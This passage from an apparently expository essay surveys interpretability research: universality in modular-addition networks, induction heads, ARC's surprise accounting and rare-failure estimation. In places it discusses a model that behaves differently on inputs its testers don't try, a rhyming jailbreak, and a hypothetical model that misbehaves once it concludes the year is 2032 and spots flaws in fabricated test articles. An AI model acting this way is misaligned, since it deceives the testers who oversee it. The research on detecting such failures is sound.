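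In the earlier clock example, 10 + 3, the sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. Since 12 = 3 × 4, these two remainders are enough to find the answer. The clock numbers that leave remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave remainder 1 after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both groups, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call such groups cosets.

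A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues say that networks instead use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with frequency 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7. If the right answer is 34, some neurons with this frequency respond most strongly to a group such as 20, 27, 34, 41 and 48. On the circle with frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the corresponding group is 53, 14, 34, 54 and 15. Each group contains four wrong answers, but 34 is the only number in both.

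McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn exact cosets when the modulus was composite, and early results seemed to support this. But networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that didn't, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. This led the researchers to replace exact cosets with approximate ones.

The theory also makes a numerical prediction. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, and we want the right answer to beat every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ. For modulus n, this is guaranteed if

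m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 59, and eight are enough for n = 5,900, a modulus a hundred times as large. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

The exception is a network that has only one hidden layer and receives the numbers without first learning how to represent them. It uses all the available frequencies, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own representation, reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but don't know why it happens.

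Several of the same researchers then compared the networks' geometry. In their theory, each neuron in the first layer after attention computes a sum of two waves before it replaces negative values with zero:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The angles φ and ψ are the neuron's phases. If they are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

Every such neuron therefore depends on a and b only through the two brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and found that the phases were nearly always close to equal, with or without normal attention. They also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the first-layer neurons of a given frequency formed the pizza's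 flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The exception was a kind of network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added or mixed together first. Its phases were unrelated, and its neurons traced out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Flattening this torus gives the pizza's disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one shared shape or a flattened version of it.

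I find the case for a shared first step persuasive, but it doesn't make the two networks identical.

Zhong and colleagues drew much of their evidence from the output scores, which depended far less on a − b in the ordinary transformer than in the constant-attention one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report some of this dependence in both, so the networks may differ only in degree. The theory also assumes that each neuron follows a single frequency. Some of the odd curves that Zhong and colleagues set aside may be several circles mixed together, which would fit this assumption, but this needs checking.

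### From a list to a principle

Research on modular addition shows how listing mechanisms can lead to a general principle. Nanda and colleagues described one mechanism, and Zhong and colleagues added a second and identified the conditions under which each appeared. McCracken and colleagues then described what the two had in common, in terms that also apply to untested moduli and networks.

The general algorithm leaves out detail. Someone who knows only that algorithm can't tell which pairs of numbers are difficult for a particular network, but someone who knows that the network uses the pizza algorithm can. A claim that networks share a general algorithm also risks being true by definition, because a vague enough description fits any two networks that add correctly. McCracken and colleagues avoid this by predicting how many frequencies a network will use, a prediction that could have been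 wrong.

Later work challenged an earlier attempt to generalise. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the rotation algorithm from modular addition to other groups, which are mathematical systems with one operation for combining two elements, such as the set of ways to reorder a list. But when another team trained networks on reordering under the same conditions, it found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues take this as support for their own theory, and conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group. They acknowledge that they haven't explored the groups between the two extremes of modular addition and reordering, so their conjecture could also fail.

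Researchers had thought that networks multiply by a different and messier method than they add, because multiplication networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the wrong choice of measurement. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents. This gives 3⁵, or 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication therefore becomes addition of exponents. When frequencies were measured with the numbers ordered by exponent, a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few of them, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

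General principles can also fail on this task. Neural collapse, a theory of classifiers, predicts that a network with P possible answers will spread them over P − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange the answers on a two-dimensional circle, and calls this a robust regularity across studies. "Robust" seems too strong given how few of Zhong and colleagues' networks had clean circles, although their standard for a clean circle was strict. Either way, neural collapse predicts far too many dimensions because it ignores the structure of the task.

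### Attention heads in language models

Evidence from modular addition may not apply to language models, because they aren't trained on a single, simple mathematical operation. The best-known candidate for a recurring mechanism in language models is the induction head.

An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward, so that each position carries a record of the token before it. The induction head can then attend to a position whose record matches the current token. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the position of "Dursley" carries the record "Mrs", so the induction head attends to that position and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

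*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. The paper tested each head on random tokens repeated in the same order. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and make that following token more likely as the output. Random text has no grammar or meaning, so a head can pass only by using the repetition.

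In language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short period marked by a bump in the loss. Most of the models' in-context learning appeared in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this learning as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th, which shows how much the extra context improves prediction. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

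Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They have strong causal evidence for this in small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. They define induction heads by behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to analyse. So a head that passes their test in a large model does the same job as one in a small model, but it might do so through a different mechanism. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

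### Five ways to be the same circuit

Trott separates several claims that people make when they say that two models have the same circuit:

| Kind of match | What the two circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
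| Configurational | They occupy similar regions or form similar shapes in the space of weights or activations |

He thinks a functional match is the minimum requirement and probably the only strict one. Researchers can use the other kinds of match to learn more about how alike two circuits are. By his account, induction heads match in the first four ways, if position means relative depth.

He tested two of these on a simpler component, the head that attends to the previous token. He used the Pythia language models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine versions of each that started from different random weights. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from a set of English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token. If A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, a head's average over a sentence of n tokens is

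R = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1)

A head that always attends to the previous token has an R of 1.

In all four model sizes, heads with a high R appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in their highest R over time. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher values of R.

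The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and their relative depth also varied across model sizes. So someone who had found the head in one model would know roughly when to expect it in another, but would still have to search for it.

Trott's experiment covers about the easiest case, since the models share an architecture and training data, and attending to the previous token is obviously useful for a language model. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them. The high correlations between models, averaging 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, are less informative than the shared starting time, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

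Previous-token heads and induction heads both perform simple operations on tokens, which every language model processes. Trott thinks this is partly why induction heads recur so widely, and it fits the comparison with evolution, where similar problems produce similar solutions. It also suggests that the evidence comes from the most favourable cases. A mechanism for deceiving a user would be much further from the basic task of predicting tokens, and we can't infer from previous-token heads whether two models would implement it in the same way.

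### Shared representations

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader form of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to Trott, it predicts that models' representations should become more alike as the models grow and train on more data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality. In this analogy, text and images are different shadows, and models that learn from either might come to represent the same underlying reality.

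If this is right, universality should be stronger in the largest models, which matter most for safety. Trott found that the times when previous-token heads formed matched more closely between larger models, and calls this possibly consistent with the hypothesis. This is weak support, because his largest model has only 410 million weights and he compared timing rather than what the models represent.

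Even if two models had very similar representations, their mechanisms could differ. Researchers often compare representations by checking whether both models treat the same inputs as similar. The clock and the pizza would pass that test at the first step, since both put the numbers on a circle, but they combine the numbers by different formulas. Two models could likewise represent "Paris" as close to "France" but retrieve the name of a capital in different ways. If representations matched, researchers building a catalogue might be able to reuse their list of features, but they would still have to trace the circuits again.

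### Making local findings add up

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning results about particular models into cumulative knowledge. Most of the procedure comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long had to decide what a recording or a lesion shows about a brain.

Hu and colleagues start from the premise that every result depends on how it was measured. Multiplication networks, for example, looked messy until researchers changed the measurement. The paper then sets out five principles, which researchers can apply in any order and revisit.

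Researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. If they find an interesting neuron, they should check whether the computation happens in that neuron or across a larger group. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the shared disc only because they studied all the neurons of one frequency together.

The second principle is to distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses. Olah's dog-head probe doesn't make this distinction, but researchers can do so by changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

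Third, an experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the same region is permanently damaged, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that depend on this one. Backup heads in language models cause a similar difficulty, so an experimenter should predict which later quantities will change and which will not.

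The fourth principle concerns how the parts work together. In one experiment, researchers silenced a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Its activity soon recovered when they silenced it on one side, but not in time for the movement when they silenced both. Each side could evidently restore the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, to change the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms of some language-model circuits stay fairly stable across training and model size, even when different components carry them out. They also cite a finding that SAEs trained separately on the same kind of activations can learn different individual features that together cover much the same set of directions. Retraining the SAE might therefore make a catalogue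 of single features out of date, but a description of the directions they span would still hold.

This advice is sensible and describes quite well how the work on modular addition progressed. But Hu and colleagues don't say how many models, or how different from one another, a researcher should examine before calling something invariant. The last principle also lets researchers defend almost any claim of universality by moving to a more abstract description whenever the details differ. They can guard against this by asking what the new description rules out. If the number of frequencies had grown in proportion to the modulus, that would have counted against McCracken and colleagues' theory. A claim about language models should likewise make predictions that could prove false.

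## Whether explanations predict behaviour not yet observed

An explanation can fit all of a network's observed behaviour and still fail on the next input, as Drori's pruned circuits did. Comparing a catalogue with a general principle therefore requires measuring how well each predicts behaviour that researchers haven't seen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, first proposed measuring how much surprise an explanation removes. It has since put more effort into a test against random sampling. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to predict its average behaviour at least as well as someone who tries it on random inputs.

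### Counting surprise in bits

In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding two amounts:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

The surprise in the explanation includes every detail that someone had to read off the network and that could have been different. If these details didn't count, a list of all the network's outputs would be a perfect explanation, because it would leave no output surprising.

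The worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

Someone with no explanation should treat each of the 256 outputs as a coin flip, which gives a total surprise of 256 bits. Knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying the gate takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND.

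The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 connections in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, while in each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Paired signals therefore start out as exact opposites. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation between paired signals would halve at each of three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE would then rise to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 78%.

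Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the halves must be TRUE, which explains every output.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
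| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Anyone who judged the work at that point would probably have given up, although another 7 bits would have completed the explanation. If real networks are like this, a nearly complete catalogue might look almost worthless and be indistinguishable from one that was never going to work.

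ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random and copied its opposite into the bottom half, so there should be no further pattern to find. For a trained network, ARC would compare the total with how strongly training selected the weights.

These explanations don't have to be proofs. A proof about a large network would have to allow for every way its parts might interact, including by accident, which ARC thinks is unworkable. ARC prefers to assume that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, much as people assume that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Circuit researchers already do this when they assume that no hidden "anti-curve detector" cancels the curve detector they have found. The assumption can be wrong, and then the explanation has to change. For example, some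 units in Drori's models might cancel each other.

### Which alternatives to count

The number of bits needed to specify a detail depends on what else it could have been. Statisticians call these alternatives the reference class. Specifying the final OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative is AND, but 2 bits if there are four equally likely kinds of gate.

Nobody has settled which alternatives to count when measuring how surprising a feature of a trained network is. Finding a curve detector in an image classifier should count as many bits of surprise if the alternatives are all possible settings of the weights, since hardly any of those contain one, but as very few if the alternatives are the classifiers people have trained, where curve detectors seem to be common. The surprise-accounting post gives no rule for choosing between these reference classes.

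This choice matters for the dispute between enumeration and general principles because a principle needs to be stated only once but can shorten the descriptions of many models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a principle takes 100 bits to state and shortens each model's description by 20 bits. The net saving over n models is 20n − 100 bits, which is −80 for one model, zero for five and 900 for fifty.

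A catalogue of one model might also take 100 bits to write down and save 110, a net saving of 10 bits from the first model. But each new model needs its own 100-bit catalogue, so n catalogues have a net saving of 10n bits. When the principle breaks even at five models, the catalogues have saved a net 50 bits. The two are equal at ten models, and after fifty the net saving is 500 bits for the catalogues and 900 for the principle.

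The illustration assumes that the principle holds for all fifty models, and whether it does is again the question of recurrence. It also treats the two strategies as rivals, although a principle that led researchers to expect curve detectors would make every catalogue less work to compile.

### Matching random sampling

Surprise accounting is hard to apply to large networks, and in 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Suppose a detector labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label over some range of inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate it is to run the model on N random inputs and take the average, which gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the labels. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" method that does at least as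 well with the same amount of computation:

average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ V/N

The method receives an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the list of weights. The explanation could contain the answer, so the method has to answer questions chosen at random from a large family.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would keep the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs and get an average of about 0.0001.

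This rule looks perverse, and it gives a badly wrong answer if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that there would then be a short reason for that behaviour, and a method that had this reason would give the right answer. The rule makes more sense for a model that may be trying to deceive its testers, since such a model would behave differently on the inputs they don't try.

If researchers can find the structure behind a rare failure, they can estimate its probability with far fewer runs than sampling alone requires. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

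ARC wants an explanation that an algorithm can use. People wouldn't have to understand it, and it might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. This avoids the question of whether people can understand alien concepts, but it gives up the human understanding that Gao and Olah both want. A person with a successful estimator would know how often a model lies but might not know why.

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights, where an average can be predicted without running the network. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Its weighted total z also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of max(0, z) is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

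In deeper layers, neurons share inputs, so their values are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking means, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with higher-order quantities that measure the departure from a bell curve. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software compares less favourably on running time.

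ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions to random logical formulas. ARC has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no useful circuits to catalogue. These results show that using the weights can be better than sampling when there is almost no structure to explain, but not that researchers can find the structure in a trained network.

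### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that it has seriously tried to understand has 432, and that attempt has failed.

ARC has spent longest on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has ten weights and reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is just the smaller one. It gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two output scores is always

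a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and training has made them equal to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore at a very slightly wrong angle. The share of inputs on the wrong side of it is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. It would take tens of thousands of random tests to estimate that rate as well.

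This explanation takes about 40 bits to specify. Fourteen bits specify the signs of the ten weights and whether each of four weights has an absolute value greater than 1. Another 4 specify which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each safe region, and 22 specify the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches how strongly training selected the weights, so it considers the network fully understood.

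The 32-weight network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for a region-by-region check to count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers found one neuron that approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build their own network with 22 hidden neurons, which is 99% accurate. But they could explain only five of the trained network's neurons in this way. Most of the other eleven have many more connections, and the small errors in each description add up.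 ARC therefore has a plausible account of part of the network but can't use it to calculate that the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, for example, 90%. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone matched sampling on this network.

Researchers have described circuits in models with billions of weights, and these descriptions pass the tests the researchers chose. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's standard may be stricter than most uses require, since a partial account could still help someone design sequences that confuse the network. Very small networks may also be unusually hard to interpret for their size, as the wider sparse models of Gao and colleagues suggest. Still, a language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so a complete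 account of the model would have to include a mechanism for doing so.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

A researcher may only need to know which of several rules a network will apply to unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correct. In the training data, every correct string was properly nested, like (()()), and every incorrect string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The two rules disagree about strings like )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, and the training data contained no such strings.

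All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but their behaviour varied widely on new ones: some counted brackets, and others came close to checking the nesting. Eighteen of the one-layer networks judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule came from a circuit left over from early training, which the networks had learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

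The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the networks' attention, using only familiar strings. Some attention heads reliably separated the positions where closing brackets first outnumber opening ones, such as the third bracket in `())(`, from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

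To test the sign properly, Li and colleagues made predictions about networks that they had not used to fit the predictor. They scored each predictor with the same ranking measure that Smith and colleagues used for their probes, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| What the prediction uses | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
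| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, the number of layers and the penalty on large weights mostly determined which rule a network learned, so predicting the rule didn't require looking inside the network. For a held-out combination of these settings, they were useless for prediction, but the attention heads still had some predictive value. This is good evidence for looking inside networks, since new models often come from new training methods. But a score of 0.73 is far from reliable, and these are tiny networks with rules that the experimenters chose.

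Li and colleagues also tested whether the networks relied on these heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with heads that consistently attended to the misplaced brackets in the new strings became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected. Networks with another kind of head, which switches its preference depending on the end of the string, became better at it. Networks with this second kind of head tended to follow the rule even though the heads interfered with it.

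Li and colleagues, however, sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the predictions used behaviour on familiar ones. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, evening out the attention tended to make nesting worse for both kinds of head. A second experiment, on 79 language models that turned statements into questions, gives cleaner evidence. To turn "the cat that can swim will sleep" into a question, a model has to move "will", the main verb's auxiliary, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary would move "can". Both rules gave the same answer in the training data. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to use the right rule on new sentences, with a score of 0.76. Evening out those heads' attention changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

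A part of a network can help predict its behaviour without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain. Li and colleagues think such prediction is a worthwhile goal in its own right. But someone who knows only the correlation can't tell when it will stop holding. The study also needed 270 comparable networks to establish the correlation, and nobody will train that many versions of a frontier model.

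Causal tests can also mislead, because a circuit that passes them on familiar text may be a poor guide to unfamiliar text. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed behaviour on new strings a great deal, and the two effects were only weakly related. Causal explanations can still lead to good predictions. The averaging circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly implied that the model would fail on long nested lists. Li and colleagues cite a similar case from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues used a model's attention patterns to construct a "visual illusion" that exposed a specific failure.

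### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) doubts that interpretability will reveal laws for future AI systems, and objects that people first found the useful regularities by measuring behaviour. Scaling laws are the obvious example, since measuring a model's loss doesn't require looking inside it.

This is still true of most practical forecasting. But developers can't learn from a forecast of the loss whether a model will deceive them, and since 2023 researchers have successfully forecast a few facts about networks' internals, such as the number of frequencies in modular addition and the geometry of belief states. Li and colleagues' result on unfamiliar training settings is a forecast of behaviour. None of these forecasts concerns what a commercial model will be able to do, so the 2023 objection is somewhat weaker as a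 claim about what is possible in principle but almost as strong as a claim about usefulness.

A more general objection is that running a complex system may be the only way to find out what it will do. Cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble their inputs, to have this property. The output for a given input is easy to compute, but nobody knows a quick way to find an input whose output is a long string of zeros. ARC accepts that people can probably do no better than treat such a function's output as random.

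A system can lack shortcuts to particular outputs and still follow simple laws about averages, as the molecules in a gas do. Even for a hash function, someone can predict that about one output in 1,024 will begin with ten zero bits, without knowing which inputs produce them. It is not yet known whether the behaviour people care about is more like the average or the individual output. Wu and colleagues are optimistic, though they acknowledge that their conjecture is bold. It implies that somebody could use a record of training to estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, which nobody has come close to doing.

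### Failures too rare to sample

Averages can also hide rare failures, such as the one-sentence rhyming jailbreak that a commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* raised as an objection to general laws.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. If a failure has probability p and testers try N random inputs, the chance that they never see it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a model fails on one in 10 million requests, a million tests have a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet the model should fail about 100 times over a billion requests. When failures are this rare, sampling can give a worse estimate of the failure rate than guessing zero without testing. For a failure rate p, the expected squared error from N samples is about p/N, while the squared error of always guessing zero is p², which is smaller whenever p is less than 1/N.

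However, the probability of a failure is an average in which each failure counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0. The commenter's objection therefore applies to averages of the wrong quantity and to averages estimated by sampling. Researchers might avoid both problems if they could calculate the probability of failure from the model's internals.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, described a test of this idea on language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model's top prediction being a particular token, such as "tree". The researchers chose tokens that were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model a billion times to find the true probabilities, but limited each estimation method to about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

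The best methods used importance sampling, which doesn't require any understanding of the model's internals. It draws inputs from a distribution Q, under which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

p = average over Q of [P(x)/Q(x) if x is a failure, otherwise 0]

Here P(x) is the input's ordinary probability. If a failure occurs on one in a million ordinary inputs but one in ten inputs drawn from Q, 1,000 samples from Q should contain about 100 failures. If each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, which is one in a million.

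The best method based on internals split the model's final activations into two parts and assumed they were independent. It could combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations, including some that never occurred. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Hilton pointed out that it used only the last hidden layer, whereas importance sampling used gradients, which also depend on the model's internals. The result is therefore a poor test of what a detailed account of the model's circuits could achieve.

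Hilton still expects methods that examine a model's internals to be necessary in the worst cases. His example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers who invent newspaper articles from 2032 may get some detail wrong, such as the president's name, and the model may detect the error. But they could randomise the details they don't know. If three neurons each activate when a different detail is correct, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active, an estimator might discover this combination without finding an article that activates all three.

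An audience member asked how to choose a suitable range of inputs when the trigger might be something nobody had imagined. Randomising details helps only if testers have roughly the right kind of input in mind. An estimate over ordinary prose, for example, wouldn't include the rhyming jailbreak. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random, so a failure that is extremely rare in ordinary use can become common once someone finds it.

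Internal methods did much better in later work on random networks. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's final value would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Their typical error was below 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, which are 100 times too small for that many samples to detect. The method still beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small to detect this way.

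Because these estimates are differentiable, developers could in principle use gradient descent to reduce the estimated chance of a catastrophe, even if none had occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried training on such estimates in a harmless setting, where a small network learned to imitate a random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The method is reliable only for random weights, but the networks that might cause a catastrophe are trained. In a 2026 overview of the research, a member of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, describes a plan to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. He thinks that inspecting a finished model may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. But he admits that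 the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in the weights to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
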